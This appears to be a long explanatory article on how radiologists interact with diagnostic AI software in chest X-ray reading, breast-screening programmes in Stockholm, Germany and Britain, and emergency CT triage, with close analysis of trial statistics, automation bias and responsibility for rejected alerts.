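Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three arrangements. In the first, the AI would prepare the clinical background before the radiologist reads the images. In the second, the radiologist would read first and the AI would then draft the report. In the third, the hospital would assign some cases to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. American hospitals can't yet use the third arrangement for diagnosis,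 because all four of the FDA's categories leave the diagnosis to a clinician.

### Which radiologists benefit

About 48% of the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did better with the AI, so a hospital might hope to give it only to those who benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify who benefits, using 140 of the same radiologists and 15 findings. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error, measured on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the range was much wider, from a 5.6-point reduction to an 8.9-point increase. After the researchers adjusted for the part of this spread due to chance, half of the radiologists still did better with the AI and the other half did worse.

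Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI before predicted which radiologists gained from the AI's advice. This is compatible with the mammography experiment's finding that very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than novices, because Yu's team measured the net effect of good and bad advice. Experienced readers who also resist correct suggestions may gain no more overall than novices who accept both kinds.

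Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a few X-rays without AI will probably do better next time, with or without it, so measuring skill and benefit on the same patients can exaggerate how much weaker radiologists gain. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another, the apparent link between lower skill and greater benefit was no longer significant.

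The size of the AI's error mattered much more. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, seeing it reduced radiologists' average error by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, seeing it increased their error by 17 points, though such large mistakes were rare.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all 227 radiologists and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Martin also considered *calibration*, here meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched her accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 85% of the time is badly calibrated. Lower accuracy and better calibration each predicted a larger gain from AI when the other was held constant. This makes sense, because a radiologist needs room to improve and must know when to doubt herself. But the effects were well under one percentage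 point for a typical difference between radiologists, and neither was significant in a subsample of 140 meant to approximate Yu's. Across all 15 findings, average accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it.

Large differences between radiologists also appear in everyday practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as they read more than 100,000 scans with software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots that the software flagged, while others accepted almost all of them. On average, radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the software was right or just started deferring to it, and agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two.

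### Newer software

CheXpert is old, but a trial at the Technical University of Munich suggests that current products may also fail to make radiologists more accurate. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the X-rays of 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial programs. None of the programs consistently improved accuracy, and some combinations of radiologist and program produced more false alarms. Three of the five radiologists read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds a case, and four felt more confident, which is a little worrying since they were no more accurate.

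The clearest contrary result concerns pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025), 18 readers, from junior radiographers to qualified radiologists, interpreted 125 X-rays. The software alone had an AUC of 0.965, and all six groups of readers improved with it, especially the juniors. The software was much stronger than CheXpert and had only one condition to find, and many of the readers weren't radiologists. These conditions favour the AI, but the conditions in many emergency departments at night would too.

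Radiologists can also ignore a good program almost completely. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested software that looks for a bowel obstruction in children on abdominal X-rays. The software found 82% of the cases. Three radiologists found 50% on their own and 48% with its help. They raised fewer false alarms with it, so they seem to have accepted its negative results but dismissed its positive ones.

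Commercial programs now compare well with many human readers on specific findings. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* (2026) compared Lunit's software with two first-year radiologists on 500 X-rays. The software caught more of the abnormalities but raised more false alarms. The expert whose readings served as the correct answers could consult AI, which may have biased the comparison in the software's favour. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem by checking X-rays against CT scans taken within four hours. In 920 emergency patients, a commercial program and an emergency physician made partly different mistakes, which makes a second opinion valuable. But counting a finding as present when either one reported it produced more false alarms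 as well as catching more disease.

General models that answer questions about images have done worse. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports that the best of six models found only 27% of the lung nodules. On a broader radiology test, qualified radiologists scored 83%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 51% and trainees 45%, according to AIgazine's *AI models score 0.51 vs human radiologists 0.83 in diagnostic accuracy test*. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores probably understate what the best ones can do now. High scores also need checking, because *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that such models can answer some questions about an X-ray without using it.

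Models trained for radiology seem to write better reports. Harrison.ai's *Domain beats generalist where it counts* cites a 2026 comparison in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham reviewed reports on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from Harrison.ai's model, compared with 16% to 57% for three others. The company has an obvious interest in publicising this, and even at best the radiologists did not accept about a quarter of its model's reports.

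### When independent judgement lowers accuracy

Hospitals and regulators usually want radiologists to consider the AI's output and then use their own judgement. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists did this and were no more accurate on average than without the AI. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more often if they had copied the AI. So if radiologists are bad at combining the AI's output with their own judgement, requiring them to judge every case independently can lower accuracy, compared with letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about.

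Blaming the individual radiologist for much of this would be unfair. To combine her 30% with the AI's 70% correctly, she has to know how often the AI gives 70% to patients she would rate at 30%, both when they have the disease and when they don't. She can't learn these rates from one X-ray, and the screen doesn't show them. The hospital or the developer could estimate them from a few thousand past readings with known outcomes, then display a combined probability or decide which cases she should read without AI.

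Hospitals may be reluctant to hide uncertain predictions. Suppose the AI gives an X-ray a 45% chance of showing an opacity, and the hospital hides this from the radiologist because radiologists do worse when they see uncertain predictions. If the radiologist misses a tumour, the patient's lawyer will ask why the hospital withheld the warning. The hospital's best answer would be that hiding such predictions made patients better off on average, but that might not persuade a jury.

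An AI that is more accurate than 78% of radiologists overall can still be wrong about a patient whose history points to something that wasn't in its input, so not every override is suspect. Yu and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to measure how each radiologist responds to a program on patients like the hospital's own before deciding whether to give it to her. A hospital that did this would learn which of its radiologists read worse with the software, and would then have to justify letting them use it.

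## Breast screening in Stockholm and Germany: which AI warnings radiologists accept

Two European breast-screening programmes recorded how radiologists responded to AI warnings about women awaiting results, whereas the chest X-ray experiment did not affect any patient's care. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists discussed each warning and decided whether to recall the woman. At 12 German sites, the radiologist who had just called the mammogram normal decided alone whether to reconsider. The Stockholm radiologists rejected about 95% of the warnings that only the AI had raised, and the German radiologists rejected 52% of theirs.

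### The AI as a third reader in Stockholm

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual while Lunit's software analyzed it in the background. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women who attended between April 2021 and June 2022. None of the three assessments drew on the others. The AI could flag a mammogram for discussion, as either radiologist could, but it could not recall a woman itself. A panel of two radiologists, not necessarily the same two, discussed every flagged mammogram with the AI's score and outlines in front of them.

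The radiologists could not see the AI's output, so a missing flag could not falsely reassure them at the first reading. Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
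| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI found 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, and it outlined the right area in all 19. It missed 23 that at least one radiologist had flagged. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, though the researchers say no funder had a role in the design or analysis.

### Whose flags the panel believed

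Dembrower's team later analysed how the panel treated flags from different readers. The figures below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The last column is the recall rate multiplied by the PPV.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | PPV among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
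|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists but not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 280 |

The panel recalled women flagged by a single radiologist three times as often as women flagged by the AI, yet the AI's flags led to the detection of twice as many cancers. Lunit (2025) called this a "trust gap". Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, also took it as a sign of distrust, and the radiologist Lars Grimm titled an accompanying editorial *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

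The gap between 22% and 3.4% is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because the panel chose which women to recall. Suppose it applied the same standard to the AI's flags and the radiologists' flags, recalling every woman whose chance of cancer it put above 2%. If most of the AI's flags pointed to scars and other things a radiologist can easily rule out, and the rest looked very suspicious, the panel would recall few of the women the AI flagged and find cancer in many of those it recalled. If the radiologists' flags were mostly faint shadows with a 3% chance of cancer, the panel would recall more women but find cancer in few of them.

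Counting cancers per 1,000 flags is fairer because it includes the women the panel dismissed. But only recalled women had further tests, so any cancers among the dismissed women are missing from the count. The comparison also depends on only 28 cancers, 19 from 1,886 AI flags and 9 from 1,858 radiologist flags. If the two kinds of flag were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time.

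The mammograms that two of the three readers flagged are better evidence that the panel treated the AI and the radiologists unequally. The AI and one radiologist flagged 632, and about 61 cancers were found among them. Both radiologists, but not the AI, flagged 629, and about nine cancers were found. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, yet the panel recalled 39% of the first group and 57% of the second. It seems to have given more weight to a second radiologist's suspicion than to the AI's, even though the AI's was a much better sign of cancer.

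These figures suggest that the panel trusted the AI too little and colleagues too much. It recalled 360 women whom both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, and nine of them had cancer, or about one in 40. A programme could reasonably think these recalls worthwhile, because deferring to the AI would have left those cancers undetected.

Dembrower and colleagues suggest that the panel tended to dismiss flags raised only by the AI because it knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Two negative readings are evidence against cancer, but a mammogram flagged by only one radiologist also had two, one from a colleague and one from the AI. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers accept another explanation, that the signs the AI picked up may have been harder for a radiologist to see.

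### The women whom the panel dismissed

The panel dismissed 1,800 mammograms that only the AI had flagged and 1,595 that only one radiologist had flagged. If it dismissed the AI's flags too readily, more cancers should later appear in the AI-only group, either as interval cancers or at the next screening. The researchers planned to check this after 23 months. In December 2024 Dembrower expected results on interval cancers by June 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*. At a European meeting that September, the Vienna radiologist Pascal Baltzer still called interval-cancer data the next step for AI in screening, Nicholls reports in *One AI, one radiologist*.

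Even complete follow-up may not show whether the Stockholm panel treated the AI's flags unfairly. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) examined Norwegian screening without AI. Consensus panels dismissed 30,242 examinations, after which 117 of the women had an interval cancer and 277 had a cancer found at the next screening. Their odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom both readers had passed. At the Norwegian rate, Stockholm would expect about seven interval cancers among the dismissed AI flags and six among the dismissed radiologist flags. A few cancers among the dismissed AI flags would therefore be normal, and only a large difference between the two groups would show unfair treatment.

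A British experiment comes closer to an answer because its researchers already knew the women's outcomes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers worked in pairs on old mammograms from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Google's software replaced the second reader, and the pairs settled the cases that needed arbitration. They overruled the AI's recall for 2,307 women who did not have cancer and 93 who did or later developed it, so about 96% of these overrides were right.

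The other 4% included most of the cancers that the AI might have caught early. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer. Arbitration removed nearly all of the AI's advantage. Afterwards, only 9% of these women still had a recall decision, compared with 6% when two humans had done the first reading.

Some of the 93 cases were not really missed opportunities, because the AI had outlined the wrong place. If the panel examined a harmless spot and found it harmless, it did its job, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 cases. Of these, the AI had outlined the wrong place in 36, only the cancer in 24, and the cancer along with other places in 20.

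The readers could compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, but the software could not, which gave them a reason to discount its warnings. Earlier images were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of the AI-assisted cases that went to arbitration overall. Warren and colleagues think some readers may have dismissed a flagged spot because it had not changed. That is usually good reasoning, but a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged too. Trust in the tool was also modest, with 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey saying they only "somewhat trusted" it.

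The Stockholm hospital replaced one of the two first readers with the AI in June 2023, without waiting for follow-up. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), recalls fell from 2.8% of women in nine months of 2018 and 2019 to 2.5% in nine months after the change, and cancer detection rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per 1,000. However, AuntMinnie's counts for the same comparison, 93 cancers among 16,217 examinations and 154 among 26,629, give rates of 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000, so it is unclear whether detection rose.

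### An alert that comes after the radiologist's decision

The German study, PRAIM, tested a different way of delivering a warning. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination, and if either found it suspicious, it went to a consensus conference. Radiologists could choose Vara's software or an ordinary viewer for each examination.

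Vara's software offered two kinds of help:

- **The "normal" tag** appeared in the worklist beside mammograms that the AI considered very unlikely to show cancer, which was 57% of them.
- **The "safety net"** covered the 1.5% that the AI considered most suspicious. The radiologist read the mammogram first. If she called it unsuspicious, an alert showed her where the AI had found something, and she had to accept or reject it.

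Vara's software shows its alerts only after the radiologist has read the mammogram, which enforces the ImageChecker's reader-first rule. However, she can see the tag before she opens the mammogram.

In the AI group, at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer. The software classified 3,959 of the group's 260,739 mammograms as suspicious enough for an alert. It showed 2,233 alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077. Consensus conferences dismissed about half of the accepted cases, and the remaining 541 women were recalled for tests, which found 204 cancers.

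Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because the second reader could have flagged some of the same mammograms. Still, the alerts led to cancer diagnoses much more often than flags raised only by the AI in Stockholm, with 91 cancers per 1,000 alerts compared with 10 per 1,000 flags. Radiologists also recalled women after 24% of the alerts, compared with 4.6% of the flags.

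Part of the explanation is that Vara's software flagged only 1.5% of mammograms, while Lunit's flagged 5.7%. If radiologists act on warnings more often when more of the warnings are correct, the developer's choice of threshold affects acceptance as much as any general attitude to machines does. The German radiologist also had an easier decision, because she could privately change her own mind, while the Stockholm panel had to contradict two colleagues.

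### The main results and how far to trust them

After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were almost the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were non-invasive DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Some of these would never have become dangerous. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

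The adjustment made a big difference. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group recalled more women (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4). The researchers had not assigned mammograms to the groups at random, and some radiologists skewed the comparison by using Vara's viewer to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switching to their ordinary software for the rest. They switched because the ordinary viewers let them enlarge all four images at once, which Vara's at first did not, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

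This habit left the control group with more of the difficult mammograms and more of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues discovered it during the study and changed their analysis to give most weight to readers who contributed to both groups. They also tested the new method on a sham intervention, where it correctly found almost no effect. But some radiologists in the control group had probably seen in the worklist that a mammogram lacked the AI's "normal" tag before they opened it elsewhere. This information may have made the control group's results look better than they would have without AI.

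The accepted alerts provide a rough check on the adjusted result without relying on the weighting. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting alerts, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated increase of 1.0 per 1,000. It therefore seems likely that AI improved detection, though the size of the gain is less certain.

Vara's chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is the paper's second author, and the company monitored the AI's output during the study. Its software is in 40% of Germany's screening centres, according to Vara's *PRAIM*, so it has a large commercial interest in the result. In the study's favour, its lead author works at the University of Lübeck, and the researchers have published the anonymised data for others to check.

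### Sixteen seconds for a mammogram tagged normal

Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds on one with a safety-net alert. It makes sense to spend the most time where cancer is most likely. Radiologists in the two groups found cancer in only 45 of the 262,055 women whose mammograms the AI considered normal.

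The reading times don't show that the tag made radiologists faster, because a plainly normal mammogram is quick to read with or without it, and the researchers could not time readings in the control group. The times also don't show whether radiologists checked tagged mammograms less carefully, which matters because those 45 cancers include only the ones that somebody noticed.

Comparing the mammograms that the software classified as normal in each group gives some reason for concern. This comparison is possible because the software assessed every mammogram, including those in the control group.

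| Mammograms the AI considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers among these women, 16 more than it did. Radiologists may have missed some by checking tagged mammograms less carefully, but then they should also have recalled fewer of these women, and they recalled slightly more. The difference in cancers found could also be due to chance, because there were so few, or to selection, because radiologists chose their own viewer.

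Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. If so, it could also make them less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI had missed. Even if all 16 missing cancers were due to the tag, the alerts would have more than made up for them. A programme could avoid any such loss and still benefit from the alerts by showing the alerts to both readers but the tag to only one, so that somebody still reads each mammogram without being told that it is normal. This would give up some of the time saved, but much less than the programme would save in the researchers' simulation, where nobody read the tagged mammograms.

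### Who answers for a rejected alert

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts. The paper doesn't report outcomes for these women, but the researchers planned to examine them over two to three years. If their risk matched that of the women whom Norwegian panels dismissed, about 15 would be diagnosed with cancer by the next screening round. At the rate among the AI recalls that the British readers overruled, about 45 would be. Both figures are rough guesses, and some of these women may have been recalled anyway because the second reader was suspicious.

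Older detection software often left no record of a dismissed mark, and Watts, who wrote the image-retention guideline for a system of 19 American hospitals, chose to delete the marks from permanent storage. Vara's software recorded what each radiologist did, so PRAIM's researchers could count rejected alerts. A reviewer with such a record could see that a radiologist called a mammogram normal, looked at an alert about a particular spot, and called the mammogram normal again. The radiologist could still say that she had judged the spot harmless, but not that she had overlooked it, and the record would not include her reason for rejecting the alert.

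A later cancer does not prove that the radiologist was wrong to dismiss an AI alert. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme, and radiologists could see signs of cancer on only 31% of the earlier mammograms. In a smaller review, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classed 17% of 46 interval cancers as missed, although the AI had given 37% its highest risk score. The alert may also have marked the wrong place, as the AI often did in the British study. A fair reviewer would compare the alert's location with the tumour's, then ask other radiologists to assess the marked area without telling them that the woman later had cancer.

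If the alert was in the right place and most of those radiologists would have acted on it, the radiologist who rejected it has a lot to explain. Dembrower takes a similar view of responsibility in Stockholm, telling Nicholls that "the radiologist is the lead and the decision maker". But radiologists in Stockholm had more support, because two of them had to agree before dismissing the AI's flag. In PRAIM, one radiologist could reject an alert alone, and the second reader would not learn of it unless she was also using Vara's viewer.

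The German programme could have sent every rejected alert to a consensus conference. The AI group already had 32,341 conferences, so another 1,156 would have added less than 4%. The British results suggest a panel would also have dismissed many of the real cancers, but it would probably have caught some. A programme that lets one radiologist reject such a warning, when a second opinion would add so little work, should share responsibility for the cancers she misses.

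*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, advises programmes that adopt AI to monitor outcomes such as recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates. These rates don't show how often radiologists reject an AI alert for a woman who has cancer. To find these cases, a programme has to link its records of alerts to later diagnoses, including those made after a woman notices a lump between screenings.

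The same records would also include alerts that no radiologist had the chance to reject. In PRAIM's control group, the software rated 3,140 mammograms suspicious enough for an alert, but both readers were using ordinary viewers that didn't show it. They will have spotted many of these cases unaided. In the AI group, the alert appeared for 56% of such mammograms because a radiologist had called them normal, and the same share of the control group's would be about 1,770. If one of these women were diagnosed with cancer a year later, she could fairly ask the screening centre why it had computed a warning about her but let each radiologist decide whether to see it.

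## Emergency CT scans: software that reorders the queue

A breast-screening programme can take days to decide how to respond to an AI warning, but a patient with bleeding in the brain, a blocked brain artery or a large clot in the lungs may need treatment much sooner. Triage software is meant to get these patients' CT scans read first. Its mistakes can harm a patient before a radiologist has looked at the scan.

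### What the software receives and whom it alerts

A triage program for brain haemorrhage analyses head CTs while the radiologist does her ordinary work. One such program, from the company Aidoc, is limited to adults and fairly modern scanners and excludes images spoiled by movement or metal, according to a technical description on the site of HL7, which sets standards for health data. The program gives a yes-or-no answer. If it detects a possible bleed, a notification with the patient's name appears on the radiologist's screen (Innolitics, 2018).

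Stroke programs may also alert the doctors who will treat the patient. A specialist who gets an alert from ContaCT can preview compressed images on a phone, but Innolitics notes that she must view full-quality images before making any decision about care.

The labels say that these products do not diagnose, and one good reason is that the absence of an alert means little. According to its FDA paperwork, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke looks for blockages only in the carotid artery inside the skull and the first stretch of one of its branches. A blockage further along would trigger no alert. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) reminded healthcare providers what such stroke software is for. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reported that the agency repeated the reminder in July 2023, after a study it had funded suggested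 that providers might not know the software's intended use. The physician Vivek Bansal told Diagnostic Imaging that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for the patient with very little time.

### Three patients on a night shift

A flagged scan moves ahead of unflagged ones but still waits behind any declared emergencies (*Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, 2023).

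Suppose one radiologist is covering several emergency departments at night. At 2:00 she finishes a case and has nine scans waiting, each of which takes ten minutes to read.

The woman in ninth place has a large bleed, and the software flags it. Because of the flag, the radiologist opens her scan at 2:00 instead of 3:20, sees the bleed and phones the emergency doctor.

The software has also flagged the man in seventh place, because a harmless calcium deposit on his scan looks like blood. The radiologist opens his scan at 2:10, recognises the deposit and reports no bleed. The false alert doesn't harm the man, but the radiologist has spent ten minutes on him that would have gone to another patient.

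The man in fourth place has a thin layer of blood over his brain, which the software misses. The radiologist would have opened his scan at 2:30, but the software moved two patients ahead of him, so she opens it at 2:50. Any other flagged scan that arrived before then would have delayed him further. If she spots the blood, her report will be correct, but it won't show that the software made him wait an extra twenty minutes.

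The same thing can happen to a patient whose condition no program looks for, such as a torn aorta in a hospital that has software only for lung clots. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), which simulates hospitals running several triage programs at once, identifies both groups as at risk of delay.

### Whether flagged patients are seen sooner

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), a study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, found no benefit from AI triage. Radiologists read 3,716 head CTs without AI and then 6,238 with a program that Radiology Business identifies as Aidoc's. Reports on scans with a bleed took an average of 147 minutes without the program and 150 with it. The radiologists caught about 99% of bleeds in both periods. Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%,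 which amounts to about 24 extra false diagnoses of a bleed among the 4,870 scans without one. The program's false alerts may have swayed them, though the two periods also involved different patients.

The result may have been disappointing partly because emergency scans don't usually wait long enough for a flag to help. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, an earlier study of Aidoc's program at another academic hospital, measured how long scans waited before a radiologist opened them.

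| Where the patient was | Flagged scans | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 201 | 72 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Hospital ward | 1,457 | 352 minutes | 390 minutes |
| Outpatient clinic | 39 | 70 minutes | 674 minutes |

The difference in the emergency department could easily be due to chance. Half of the emergency scans there waited only about 15 minutes, whether or not the software flagged them. The software also takes time to run, an average of 12 minutes in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a 2026 study of 375 emergency patients. Outpatients gained the most because scans that nobody thought urgent can go unread for half a day. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes a similar study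 in which the median time to a report on flagged non-urgent scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. The radiologists in that study did not know that software had reordered their queue.

*Real-world impact of an AI-driven teleradiology workflow for intracranial hemorrhage detection* (Bani-Sadr, Cotena and colleagues, 2026) is the most favourable recent study of emergency scans. It compared 283 patients from June 2020, before a teleradiology network introduced AI, with 289 from June 2021. Reports arrived 27 minutes sooner on average. But moving one scan up a queue pushes others down, so reordering alone can't do much to shorten the overall average wait. Some of the improvement probably came from faster reading or from other changes during that year. Time to assessment fell by 31 minutes for patients with bleeds, whom the software is meant to help, but there were only about 35 of them in each group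 and the fall was not statistically significant. Three of the seven authors work for Avicenna.AI, which sells triage software.

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) reports that results for lung clots also conflict. It predicts the time saved based on the program's accuracy, how common clots are, how fast scans arrive, how long they take to read and how many radiologists are on duty. A hospital with enough radiologists to keep the queue short gains little from reordering it.

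Sending the alert to the treating team may matter more than moving the scan up the queue. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a group of stroke patients in which AI alerts came with a 23-minute reduction in the time from arrival to the start of clot removal. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* reports that in a hospital network that sent lung-clot alerts to a specialist response team, yearly transfers rose from 36 to 72 and then 75, and clot-removal procedures rose from 10 to 18 and then 28. These figures don't show whether more patients survived, and evidence on outcomes is thin. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a hospital where the average stay for patients with brain haemorrhage fell from 10.9 days to 9.6 after it adopted Aidoc's triage system, but many other things can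 shorten a hospital stay.

### What radiologists did with the flags

The largest detailed count of disagreements comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose teleradiology service reads scans remotely for its hospitals. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) covers 61,704 head CTs from January 2023 to February 2024.

| | Radiologist reported a bleed | Radiologist reported no bleed |
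|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the scan | 1,192 | 4,464 |
| AI did not flag it | 384 | 52,281 |

The VA's radiologists rejected 79% of the flags, giving a positive predictive value of 21%. Only 2.7% of the VA's scans showed a bleed, so even a good program would have raised many false flags. About four out of five patients who were moved ahead of the man with the missed bleed would have had no bleed. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected between 12% and 30% of the flags for lung clots.

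Scans with a false flag took 62 seconds longer to read than other scans without a bleed, which added up to about 77 hours over the 14 months. The study concludes that this lost time may outweigh the tool's benefits where bleeds are rare. However, the software did not cause all of the extra time, because many of the false flags came from old strokes, calcium deposits and the effects of surgery, and scans like those take longer to read anyway.

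The numbers in the table add up to only 58,321 scans. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) report in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* that the program returned an error for the other 3,383, or 5.5% of the total. The study left these out when it calculated that the program caught 75.6% of bleeds. But an error, like a missed bleed, does not move a patient up the queue. If bleeds were as common among these scans as among the rest, about 91 more patients had a bleed and no flag, and the share of bleeds flagged falls to about 72%.

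The VA's table also uses the radiologist's report as the correct answer. A bleed that she and the software both missed counts as a correct negative, and a real bleed that the software flagged but she dismissed counts as a false flag. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) covers 332,809 head CTs from 37 American practices. Aidoc's program flagged 13,569 of them, and radiologists reviewed the images from 200 of the flagged scans. The original reports had correctly rejected every false flag in the sample but had omitted about 6% of the real bleeds, which the VA's table would count as the software's mistakes.

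### How performance changes, and who notices

Avicenna.AI also made the program that the VA used, which caught 75.6% of bleeds there. In the study by Bani-Sadr and colleagues, the AI caught 97.3% and had a PPV of about 77%, judging by the study's other figures. The PPV was higher partly because bleeds were more than four times as common in that study. But if the VA's program had been as accurate as the one in the study, its PPV would still have been about 40%, nearly twice what the VA got, so a hospital that relied on the study's figures would have expected better results than the VA saw.

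Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of a flag being false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on others. If half of a hospital's flags were false, a sevenfold increase in the odds would raise that share to 87%. The estimate comes from only 200 scans, so it may be quite inaccurate, but a hospital that changes its scanners has good reason to retest its software.

Radiologists would struggle to notice if a program started missing more bleeds, just as they would with cancers on mammograms, and the vendor may not notice either. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* that some vendors don't monitor their programs locally and that the rest do so incompletely. Hospitals that ask radiologists to confirm each AI result as they work often meet resistance.

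Flanders and colleagues therefore used language models to extract the radiologist's conclusion from each report on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, then compared it with the output of Viz.ai's program. The method is cheap enough to run on every scan, but it depends on clear reports. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones that disagreed with the AI, and could not tell from 14% of them whether the patient had a fresh bleed. For example, a report that says "no change" doesn't show whether there is a bleed unless the reader also has the previous report. The language models also misclassified bruises on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull. The radiologists who wrote the reports had already seen the AI's result, so any who repeated its errors would have made the program look more accurate.

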